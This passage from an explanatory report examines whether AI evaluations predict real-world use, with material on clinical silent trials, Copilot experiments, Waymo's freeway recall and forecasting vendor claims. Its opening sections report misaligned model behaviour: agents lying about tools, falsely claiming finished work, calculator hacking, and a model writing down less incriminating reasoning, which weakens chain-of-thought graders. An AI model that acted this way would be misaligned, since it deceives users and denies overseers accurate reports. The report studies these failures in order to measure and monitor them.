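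The predictions were worst for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. They also report an average error of only 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment behaviours, including these six, so the two figures presumably average the errors differently. By either figure, short chats from 2023 are a poor basis for forecasting how a coding agent will behave.

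An outsider usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment behaviours grew only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for one of them, presenting uncertain information as certain, roughly tripled.

WildChat at least lets researchers test every company's models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge which replies were misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This agreement doesn't show that either test predicts real use, and Sheahan and Carroll could not check their results against other companies' private data. They also acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's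 models, though an older OpenAI judge produced almost the same ranking.

### What the forecasts leave out

The ChatGPT forecasts exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. They also exclude users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. A bank that builds a customer-service agent on GPT-5.4 therefore can't use these rates to estimate its own risk.

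OpenAI also measured the "real" rates itself. The same grader labels replies before and after release, so some of its mistakes cancel out in the comparison. If it misses half of all harassment both times, for example, the forecast may match the later measurement perfectly while both are half the true rate. The comparison therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict what its grader will flag. OpenAI had validated the graders beforehand, but acknowledges that the one for false statements of fact raises more false alarms than the others.

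Some of the graders depend on reading the model's chain of thought, which may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, and that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning. If the graders read the chain of thought, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the drop could be misbehaviour they failed to recognise. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

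Forecasts may also miss new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers say their audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but they ran it afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They calculated that this probably rules out any new behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour that common should occur about 20 times in the sample, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The calculation assumes that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence for this is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

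OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to look for them with deliberately hostile tests. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million, but that failure would happen about ten times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations.

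## Which evaluation designs come closest to real use?

OpenAI could simulate GPT-5.4's deployment because it had hundreds of thousands of its users' conversations. A buyer has no such archive for a product it hasn't bought, but it has its own cases and staff, and it can refuse to pay until it sees results. The table lists six ways to use these advantages, from the cheapest to the closest to real use.

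| Design | Cause of error it removes | What it still misses | Cost and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration scripted by the buyer | The presenter's choice of cases | Uncommon failures | A few days, almost no risk |
| Retrospective test on recent local data | A different mix of cases | Problems with live data | Weeks of an analyst's time, some risk to privacy |
| Silent running | Differences between stored and live data | How staff respond | Months, plus the work of connecting the system; little risk |
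| Supervised use by ordinary staff | Wrong assumptions about users | What staff do when nobody is checking | Supervisors' time, some risk to real cases |
| Staged rollout | Too few cases to reveal uncommon failures | What would have happened without the system | Later benefits, real harm to the first users if it fails |
| Randomised or stepped rollout | Other changes at the same time | Later versions and other organisations | The most planning, and the same risk of real harm |

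A company choosing software to draft advertisements might reasonably stop after the second test. A hospital buying a system that affects treatment should go further, but it should still start with the quick tests, which can eliminate a bad product before anyone spends months on it.

### Tests on the buyer's own cases

For a scripted demonstration, the buyer might take 30 cases at random from last month's work and write down what a correct result would be for each. The vendor sees the cases only on the day of the demonstration and provides the version it is selling. The buyer's staff operate the system and log any help from the vendor.

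Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's tasks came close to this design. The coding agent Devin shows why such testing is worth the effort. According to Chowdhury and Kumar in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Devin attracted attention with impressive demonstrations and benchmark results, but performed unevenly in hands-on trials and wrote slow, error-prone code on complex problems. Chowdhury and Kumar both run organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in persuading companies to test more.

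A test of thirty cases can reveal that a product is poor, but it is too small to measure a good product's accuracy precisely. If a product gets 24 of 30 right, its true accuracy could be from about 61% to 92%. Comparing two products on the same cases requires less evidence, because only the cases where they differ matter. If they differ on six cases and the same product is right every time, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time.

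A retrospective test uses many more cases. The buyer locks the product's version and settings, runs the product on several months of past cases that are newer than its training data, and compares its output with what happened. Each case should include only the information that staff had at the time.

### A model that failed silently

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that passed a retrospective test and then failed on live cases. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had trained it to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data.

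From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on images from new patients without showing the predictions to the patients' clinicians. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At its alert threshold, the model flagged all 523 kidneys.

The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right. But when the researchers gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, the AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. No test on the original images could have revealed this fault, because they were all JPEGs.

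The team had found the fix by experimenting on data from the first silent trial, so the 0.85 might have been too high. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91. Even then, the reported sensitivity and specificity imply that about four in five warnings would have been wrong.

### How many alerts, and how long a run?

Suppose a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year runs a sepsis model silently. Prevalence is 4%, so 400 patients have sepsis and 9,600 don't. With 60% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the model raises 240 true alerts and 1,440 false ones. That makes 1,680 alerts a year, between four and five a day, and one in seven is correct.

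The hospital should decide before the run how many alerts it will tolerate. If staff will accept at most k alerts for each real case, the model passes only if

1 − specificity ≤ (k − 1) × sensitivity × prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)

With a limit of six, the right-hand side is 5 × 0.60 × 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or 0.125. The model would need a specificity of at least 87.5%, so it fails. The hospital could raise the alert threshold, but the model would then miss more patients. The hospital therefore also needs a minimum sensitivity, perhaps 50%, and should reject the model if no threshold meets both limits. It should set these limits before seeing the results, because people who have spent a year on the project will otherwise be tempted to accept seven alerts. It should also choose the threshold on the first part of the run and check it on the rest, since the best-looking threshold will look good partly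 by chance.

The necessary length of the run depends mainly on how many patients have sepsis. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

n = s × (1 − s) × (1.96 ÷ d)²

patients with the condition. Dividing n by the prevalence gives the number of admissions.

| Margin of error for a sensitivity of 60% | Patients with sepsis | Admissions | Length of run |
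|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 93 | 2,300 | 12 weeks |
| ±5 percentage points | 369 | 9,200 | 11 months |
| ±3 percentage points | 1,025 | 25,600 | 2½ years |

The hospital could use twelve weeks of results to decide whether to continue, though it would learn little about winter from a summer run. Estimating specificity takes much less time because most patients don't have sepsis. After one month, the hospital would know specificity to within about 2.5 points, while its estimate of sensitivity could still be wrong by 17 points.

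Some published silent runs are too short to test a model for a rare condition. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model silently for six months, covering 1,052 admissions. The model predicted how long each patient would stay, so every admission supplied a result. If 4% of those admissions had involved sepsis, a sepsis model would have had only about 42 cases in the same run.

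The hospital must also look for patients the model missed, because reviewers who check only flagged patients can calculate the PPV but not the sensitivity. In the example, 160 of the 8,320 admissions without an alert are sepsis cases, so a random sample of 500 unflagged records would contain about ten missed cases, enough for a rough estimate. Many researchers skip this work. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patients. The review also found no formal guidelines for these trials.

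Silent running also raises an ethical problem, because clinicians don't see the 240 correct warnings. The hospital has to decide in advance whether a researcher who notices a patient in danger may alert them.

### Ordinary staff, and why a pilot may flatter

*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, a study of decision tools for clinicians, argues that an evaluation can predict successful use only if it requires people to respond to the tool. In supervised use, typical staff apply the system to real cases while an experienced colleague checks each decision before it takes effect. The organisation records how long the work takes, when staff overrule the system and what the supervisor corrects. Google's researchers took a similar approach in Thai clinics, where they learned about rejected photographs and slow connections by observing ordinary nurses, but they did not check every decision.

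Many pilots overstate the benefit of an AI system because the staff who take part gain more from it than their colleagues would. Suppose a fifth of a company's employees volunteer for a pilot and save five hours a month each, while the other four-fifths would save one. The pilot would show an average saving of five hours, but the average once the whole company used the system would be 1.8 hours (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1). Help from vendor engineers on site can inflate the pilot's result further.

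Surveying users makes the bias worse if satisfied users are more likely to answer. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, surveyed about 200 of the most active users of Copilot's code suggestions during a trial of a new version. Of the 25 who replied, three had noticed an improvement and the other 22 had noticed no difference. They knew they were in an experiment and had to compare the new version with their memory of the old one. The survey would have missed anyone who had switched the suggestions off in annoyance. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the answers do not establish that quality improved or stayed the same.

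A company can prevent much of this bias by choosing whole teams at random, including their reluctant members, and counting everyone it chose, even those who stop using the tool. It should set a date for the vendor's engineers to leave and judge the pilot on the weeks after that. If the company expects to keep paying for their help, it should include that cost in the business case. Time logs are safer evidence than users' opinions, because people can misjudge their own speed, as the programmers did.

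### Releasing in stages

In a staged rollout, an organisation releases the system to a small share of users or sites and widens the release only if the results meet conditions set beforehand. By the rule of three, a stage needs about 3,000 uses without a serious failure to show that such failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, introduced freeway driving by area. It had allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Introducing a system in stages protects people only if a bad result in one stage can stop the next. The Phoenix pay system also went live in two stages, but the second went ahead in the same month that widespread pay errors appeared.

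A staged rollout has no built-in comparison. If complaints fall after a launch in March, the cause could be the system or a quieter season. Randomly assigning users to work with or without the system solves this problem, because the season affects both groups. In a stepped rollout, every site eventually gets the system, in random order. A hospital could add two of its 12 wards each month and compare the wards that have the system with those still waiting. This suits an organisation that wouldn't permanently withhold the system from anyone.

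Staff on one ward influence each other, so such a trial usually has to assign whole wards or whole clinicians. This increases the number of patients it needs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients in each group and ρ measures how similar results are within a group. With 50 patients per clinician and a ρ of only 0.02, the trial needs almost twice as many patients.

Copilot's developers used randomised experiments to test a new model meant to replace two older ones. On an offline test of completing several lines of code, it scored 82.3%, compared with 75.9% for one of the older models. In a live experiment, users with the new model dismissed 12% more suggestions than users with the old pair, and 12% less accepted code was still in place after five minutes. The live comparison was harder because the old pair included a model that specialised in completing code.

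The developers then kept the same model but changed the editor software that decides when and how to show a suggestion. Dismissals were 10% lower than with the old model and software. The reduction was not statistically significant after correcting for the 12 measures they examined, but the contrast between the experiments suggests that the software around the model mattered a great deal. An offline test of the model alone couldn't have measured the software's effect.

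In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 randomised trials of clinical AI (81%) had positive results on their main measure. This figure isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a hospital's next purchase will work. Trials are expensive, so researchers tend to run them on systems that already look promising, and some unsuccessful trials may never be published.

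### Judging a test by what it predicts

Most buyers can't run a randomised trial of every product, so they need to know which cheaper test has the highest predictive validity, meaning that the products it ranks highest also do best in use. Suppose five products finish a test in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a year of use puts them in the order B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement:

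ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a product's two ranks, and n is the number of products. Four of the five products moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. A test with a lower correlation would be a worse guide for a buyer, even if its questions were harder. However, five products are too few to choose between tests with confidence, since a random order would agree this well or better about 7% of the time.

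*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging public rankings of AI agents by whether they hold under three changes: new scenarios of the same kind, a different type of equipment, and requests in different words. In one study the paper cites, an industrial maintenance agent's success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests were as vague as those operators make.

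A correlation describes a whole ranking, so they also suggest a score for each agent:

PV = α × average score − β × instability of rank − γ × spread of scores

The formula's last two terms penalise an agent whose rank changes between tests or whose results vary widely from task to task. The weights α, β and γ do not have set values, so nobody can yet use the formula to choose a product.

Patel and colleagues draw their main evidence from a 149-team competition with a public ranking and a hidden final test. In the planning contest, the public and final rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams. In the execution contest, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.64 and 0.45. Both rankings came from tests, and Patel and colleagues say they have no data linking such rankings to results in industry, such as how often operators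 overrule an agent.

Two studies of programming tools come closer to real use. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 11 AI tools that comment on programmers' code. One ranking scored the tools against 136 issues that experts had listed in 50 proposed changes. The other was based on whether developers acted on the tools' comments in hundreds of thousands of changes to public projects. The rankings had a correlation of 0.69 for precision, the share of comments that were useful, but −0.05 for F1, which combines precision with the share of issues found. The experts had listed every issue they could find, while developers fixed only the ones that mattered to them.

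A buyer could therefore use the expert test to predict which tool will waste the least of its programmers' time, but not which will have the best F1 in use. Even the 0.69 is uncertain (the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94), and both measurements covered roughly the same period, so neither was a forecast. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

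Gong and colleagues compared their offline scores with the results of 20 live Copilot experiments. None of the relationships they report was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The most promising score was the ratio of acceptances to rejections in an offline test. Models with a higher ratio tended to have fewer suggestions dismissed in real use.

These results may understate how useful the offline tests were. The team had used such tests to decide which models to try on users. It also left out four experiments that it had stopped early, mostly because users were clearly getting worse results. A test can appear to predict nothing if the comparison includes only models that passed it. Universities have a similar problem when they check whether entrance exams predict grades, because they have no grades for rejected applicants.

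Hardly any of the data needed for a proper study of how well tests predict real use exist. Such a study would need test scores for dozens of products from before deployment, later results for the same versions in comparable workplaces, and one measure of success that every workplace used. It would also need some products that tested badly, which few organisations want to buy.

### Who should run the test?

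Zhang and colleagues repeat an observation that every code-review vendor that publishes a benchmark ranks first on it. The American military has long separated the tester from the developer to avoid such results. A manufacturer and the programme office that buys from it test whether a weapon meets its specification. Before full production of a major weapon, the law also requires an operational test, in which typical troops use it under realistic combat conditions. In 1983 Congress created a separate office to oversee these tests, and its director reports to the secretary of defence and to Congress.

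A manufacturer's employees may take part in an operational test of a weapon only to the extent that they would help operate, maintain or support it in war. A hospital or company could adopt the same rule by letting the vendor's engineers help during a pilot only as much as the contract will require them to help afterwards.

Few buyers can afford their own testing agency, but they can have someone other than the project's sponsor choose the cases and report the results. Hiring an outsider isn't enough if the sponsor controls the interviews, as happened in the review where outsiders declared Phoenix ready. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a fuller procedure, with interview questions for everyone from managers to affected members of the public. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing.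 They found problems in both, but have not shown that systems assessed this way perform better later.

Outsiders often lack the data to evaluate a system in real use. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that the company operating a system usually has the best records of how much people use it and what went wrong, but also has an interest in the conclusion. In their Waymo example, public crash reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so a good comparison depends on the company's own figures.

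### What Waymo's record could not predict

Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

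Independent researchers also found a lower crash rate, though the difference was smaller. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, although in Austin its rate was higher than human drivers'. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts only 64 such crashes by Waymo's driverless cars in total, so the Austin result probably depends on very few crashes.

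This is far more evidence than most AI systems have, but it did not predict what happened on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

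The 82% figure measures crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anything. It also averages over all the driving in five metropolitan areas, while passengers in California had been able to take freeway trips only since November 2025. An earlier version of Waymo's analysis compared its cars with people driving on surface streets. Even a regulator who accepted every number in the record would know little about how the cars would respond to a closed freeway lane.

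Waymo had also said that its cars passed safely through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist (2026). That number covers many kinds of construction zone, but to estimate the risk, a regulator would need to know how often the cars met closed freeway lanes and ramps.

Even that count could mislead, because the failures came in groups. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, a filing with the federal road safety regulator, describes six cases of Waymo cars driving past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a regulator would need to know how many different closures the cars had passed, as well as how many times they had passed them.

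Freeway incidents in the spring had already led to a recall, a pause in May and corrective changes. Waymo began restoring freeway service in late July, but California's regulator says the cars kept entering active construction zones. A repaired system is a new version, so evidence that the repair works has to come from new cases. Because Waymo had limited freeway driving to some areas and kept it separate from surface-street service, it could at least withdraw the part that was failing. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which amounts to a return to supervised use.

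### Testing again after launch

Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua quotes, cautions that Waymo's current software may differ from the software that drove many of the recorded miles. Buyers of ordinary software have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues detected eight abrupt changes in the live scores of six code-review tools in early 2026, and five of the changes coincided with announced vendor updates. A company that approved one of these tools in February could have been using a noticeably different product by April.

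The buyer's own circumstances also change. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, an overview of earlier reviews, describes how clinical models can deteriorate when patients, scanners, record-keeping or working practices change. One review it covers found that 84% of frameworks for introducing clinical AI deal with planning, but only 24% deal with improving the system after launch. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) identify a major gap in local evidence of performance, fairness and safety.

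A hospital can close some of this gap by repeating its local validation on a schedule and whenever the vendor updates the model or the hospital changes its records system. In the sepsis example, suppose sensitivity drops from 60% to 45%, and the hospital investigates any result that would be unusually low for a model with 60% sensitivity. A quarterly check on 100 patients with sepsis would detect the drop about 86% of the time, compared with about 42% for a check on a single month's 33 patients. Alert counts are available immediately, so a sudden change in the weekly total can prompt an earlier investigation.

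Measuring accuracy also becomes harder once staff act on the alerts. If a nurse treats a patient promptly and prevents sepsis, a simple comparison with the final diagnosis counts the alert as false. Reviewers therefore need to judge the patient's condition at the time of the alert.

Repeated testing costs money, and small clinics may not have an analyst to do it. They could share the work with other clinics that use the same version of the system, provided each still checks a sample of its own cases. Regulators and buyers also need a rule for when nobody does the test. An approval could name the version and place it covers, and expire on a fixed date unless the organisation submits new results.

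## How can a buyer turn a vendor's claim into a forecast?

A buyer often has to sign a contract before it has any results of its own. It doesn't have to choose between believing the vendor's figure and ignoring it, because it can adjust the figure in six steps:

1. Restate the claim as an outcome that someone can measure, with a date.
2. Find a reference class of similar past systems with known results.
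3. Start from the typical result in that class.
4. Move towards the vendor's figure, and move further if the evidence behind it is good.
5. Give a range as well as a single number.
6. Write the forecast down, and score it when the date arrives.

### Restating the claim

The claim "an AUROC of 0.82" is too vague to be a forecast, because its truth depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues got results from 0.85 to 0.94 for a single model by changing the definition. A hospital might restate the claim as "In 2027, among adults admitted from our emergency department, the model's highest score before the onset of sepsis, as Sepsis-3 defines it, will have an AUROC of 0.82."

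The hospital should also decide who will do the calculation and check that its records contain the data needed. Dutta and colleagues checked their automated sepsis labels against 35 randomly chosen patient records. It is better to discuss any vendor objections to the restated claim before signing the contract.

### Kahneman, Tversky and the outside view

The idea of starting from similar cases comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977). In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for DARPA, they argued that people who plan a project concentrate on its details and neglect what happened to similar projects. A building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or storms. Each is unlikely, but there is a good chance that at least one will happen. Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting optimism the "planning fallacy". Later writers call a forecast from the details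 the "inside view" and a forecast from similar cases the "outside view".

Flyvbjerg (2006) retells an example from Kahneman in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to need 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

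Kahneman and Tversky didn't want forecasters to discard their own judgement. They imagined an expert who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The expert thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between his predictions and actual sales (2 × 0.80 − 1), so he should move 60% of the way from the average to his own estimate:

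4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

If his hunches were no better than a coin toss, the correlation would be zero and he should forecast 4,000 for every book.

Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a method for construction budgets, known as reference class forecasting, which the British government adopted for large transport projects in 2004. His method relies more heavily on the class. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), forecasters first assume that a project will do no better or worse than its predecessors. They can then adjust for whatever makes it different. For a rail project estimated at £4 billion, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), planners should add either £1.6 billion to have an even chance of staying within budget or £2.7 billion to cut the risk of an overrun to 10%.

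### Does it improve forecasts?

In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their method. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 later papers and found generally positive results. In one study, the method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. Another found it more accurate for British projects than a rival method was for American ones, although differences between the countries could explain the result.

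Some results were less favourable. Iceland's road authority had little to gain from the method because its forecasts were already good. In a large Danish public project, the method did not improve the estimates, and the researcher argued that people with a stake in the outcome were still shaping them. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have prevented some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones. Similarly, a buyer who discounts every vendor's claim risks rejecting good products along with bad ones.

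Most of this evidence concerns construction, so applying the method to AI accuracy is an extrapolation. Cantarelli and colleagues report that project sponsors may submit lower estimates if they expect an official to raise them. AI vendors could likewise inflate their claims if buyers routinely marked them down.

The main objection is that the forecaster chooses the reference class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as "both art and science". A broad class contains many cases that aren't really comparable, while a narrow one may contain too few to show a pattern.

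The choice of reference class can change a forecast considerably. When other researchers tested Epic's five prediction models, the AUROC was on average about 0.09 lower than the company had reported. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of models for another hospital emergency, lists seven studies that give results for both the developers' data and new data. In those studies, AUROC fell by about 0.05 on average, using the midpoint where a study gives several results. A claimed AUROC of 0.82 would therefore become 0.73 based on the Epic models and 0.77 based on the kidney injury models.

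The Epic class suits a hospital buying from Epic, and the kidney class might suit one adopting a university's model. A buyer should choose its class before calculating the answer and write down why. If two classes seem equally reasonable, it should try both and widen its range to include both results.

### How much weight to give the claim

Statisticians call the move from a claim towards the class average "shrinkage". The formula is

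forecast = m + w × (c − m), where w = V ÷ (V + E)

- m is the average true result in the reference class.
- c is the vendor's claim, after subtracting the average exaggeration in similar claims.
- V is the variance between true values, which measures how much the systems in the class really differ. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)
- E is the claim's error variance, which measures how far such claims scatter around the truth once the average exaggeration has been removed.
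- w is the weight on the claim, between 0 and 1.

The weight w ranges from near 0, when systems are much alike and claims are noisy, to near 1, when systems differ a lot and claims are precise enough that the buyer can mostly believe them. Weighting the claim by w also corrects for the winner's curse. For example, if ten products are all 80% accurate, V is zero, so the forecast for the top scorer is 80% however well it did in the test.

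Shrinking estimates toward the average matters less when a few systems are far better than the rest. A reader made this point about charities in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *how much do you believe your results*. If the best option is ten standard deviations above the average, ordinary measurement error can't explain much of its lead.

### A sepsis model with a claimed AUROC of 0.82

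Epic's five models fell short of the company's claims by 0.01, 0.03, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.15, using the midpoint of the company's range for sepsis. The average shortfall is 0.09, so a buyer would turn a new claim of 0.82 into a forecast of 0.73.

The formula then reduces the 0.73 slightly. The five models' AUROCs in outside tests averaged 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.072, and the shortfalls had a standard deviation of 0.067. The weight is therefore 0.072² ÷ (0.072² + 0.067²), or about 0.53, and the forecast is 0.70 + 0.53 × (0.73 − 0.70), or about 0.72. The reduction is small because 0.73 was already close to the average. A claim of 0.95 would fall to 0.86 after the subtraction and to about 0.79 after shrinkage.

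For a single hospital, an 80% range around 0.73 runs from about 0.58 to 0.87. It allows for differences between models, differences between hospitals using the same model (a standard deviation of about 0.06), and the small number of models. Patel and colleagues estimated that at least 93% of the variation in each model's results reflected real differences between the tests rather than chance. The vendor's 0.82 falls within the range, so the class doesn't disprove the claim, but it does suggest that the hospital shouldn't build its plans around that figure.

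Five models from one vendor are a small reference class, and two of them had very few outside tests. Leaving out any one of the five would give an average shortfall between 0.08 and 0.11.

### Where the rule would have failed

Epic's second sepsis model can be used to test the rule, because its results were not used to calculate the 0.09. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Subtracting 0.09 from the midpoint gives a forecast of about 0.75, but the model averaged 0.87 across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. The forecast was 0.12 too low, while the midpoint of Epic's own range was less than 0.03 too low. The top of the forecast's 80% range would have been about 0.90, below the 0.92 at MetroHealth.

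A buyer could have had good reasons to expect results different from those of the class. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) asks for "very robust, reliable and clear evidence" that a project's risks differ from those of its class. Epic's offer to let hospitals tune the model wouldn't have met that standard, because it showed only that tuning was possible. Results from hospitals that had tuned the model and tested it on later patients would have been much better evidence.

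The hospital's own data would have been the best evidence. If it had tuned the model, run it without showing clinicians the output until 100 patients had developed sepsis, and measured an AUROC of 0.85, the standard error would have been about 0.024. That result would have had a weight of about 0.9, giving a forecast of about 0.84, and the hospital would hardly have needed the vendor's figure.

Tuning may not have been the main reason the rule failed. All four systems had tuned the model, so their results can't show how much tuning helped. Epic had also replaced the definition of sepsis that caused much of the trouble with version 1. The choice of patients probably mattered too, since this study included many emergency patients who went home, and even version 1 generally scored better in it. A hospital that had first restated the claim for its own patients would have known which study's results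 to compare it with.

### A customer-service agent

A buyer needs to break some claims into parts before adjusting them. In an example with invented numbers, a vendor says its agent "resolves 80% of enquiries", and the buyer's staff spend $300,000 worth of time a month on enquiries. The buyer may expect to save $240,000 a month, but the actual saving depends on three shares.

| Invented input | Low | Best guess | High |
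|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts that the agent attempts | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Share of those resolved with no repeat contact within a week | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Share of staff time on those contacts saved, net of checking and corrections | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| All three multiplied | 15% | 31% | 51% |

The best guess is a saving of 31% of staff time, or about $94,000 a month. If the range for each input is an 80% range and the errors are independent, the 80% range for the saving is about 20% to 42%. This is narrower than the range in the bottom row because the three inputs are unlikely to all be low or all be high.

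The 31% is still too high if the agent mostly resolves easy enquiries. If those take staff only 60% as long as the average enquiry, the saving falls to about 19%, or $56,000, which is still more than a fee of $30,000 a month. At the low end of the range, the saving is about $36,000, only about $6,000 more than the fee.

The next thing to measure is the share of contacts attempted, because it has the widest range in the calculation. The buyer can narrow that range without the vendor's help by sorting a few hundred past enquiries. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that experienced staff may be poor at predicting how an AI system will perform but are good at describing what their own work requires. Staff can therefore estimate how many enquiries need a refund, an exception or access to another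 system, but the buyer needs a trial to find out how many of the rest the agent resolves.

### Scoring the forecast

People's ranges are usually too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters did much better at predicting the next day's temperature, probably because they made the same kind of forecast every day and soon learned the result. A company that buys a few AI systems a year won't get that much practice, but it can still record its forecasts and the results.

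The buyer should record the forecast, its range, the reference class and the date, and nobody should edit the record later. If a buyer has made ten forecasts with 80% ranges, about eight results should fall inside them. If only four do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because accurate ranges would contain so few results less than 1% of the time.

The buyer can grade a forecast of a yes-or-no outcome with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A buyer who gives the agent a 70% chance of saving at least 20% of staff time scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

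The buyer should also score the vendor's original figure. If the vendor's figures are repeatedly closer to the results than the buyer's forecasts are, the buyer is discounting too much. The buyer then adds each result to the reference class. Adding Epic's second sepsis model to the other five reduces the average shortfall from 0.09 to 0.07, so the forecast for the next claim of 0.82 would be 0.75.

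### Contract terms that test the claim

A vendor's claim can be more informative when it is backed by a contract tied to results, because a vendor that knows its figure is inflated has more to lose by signing. A refusal to sign is weaker evidence, since a small company may believe its figure but be unable to bear the risk. Both sides can also manipulate the contract's terms.

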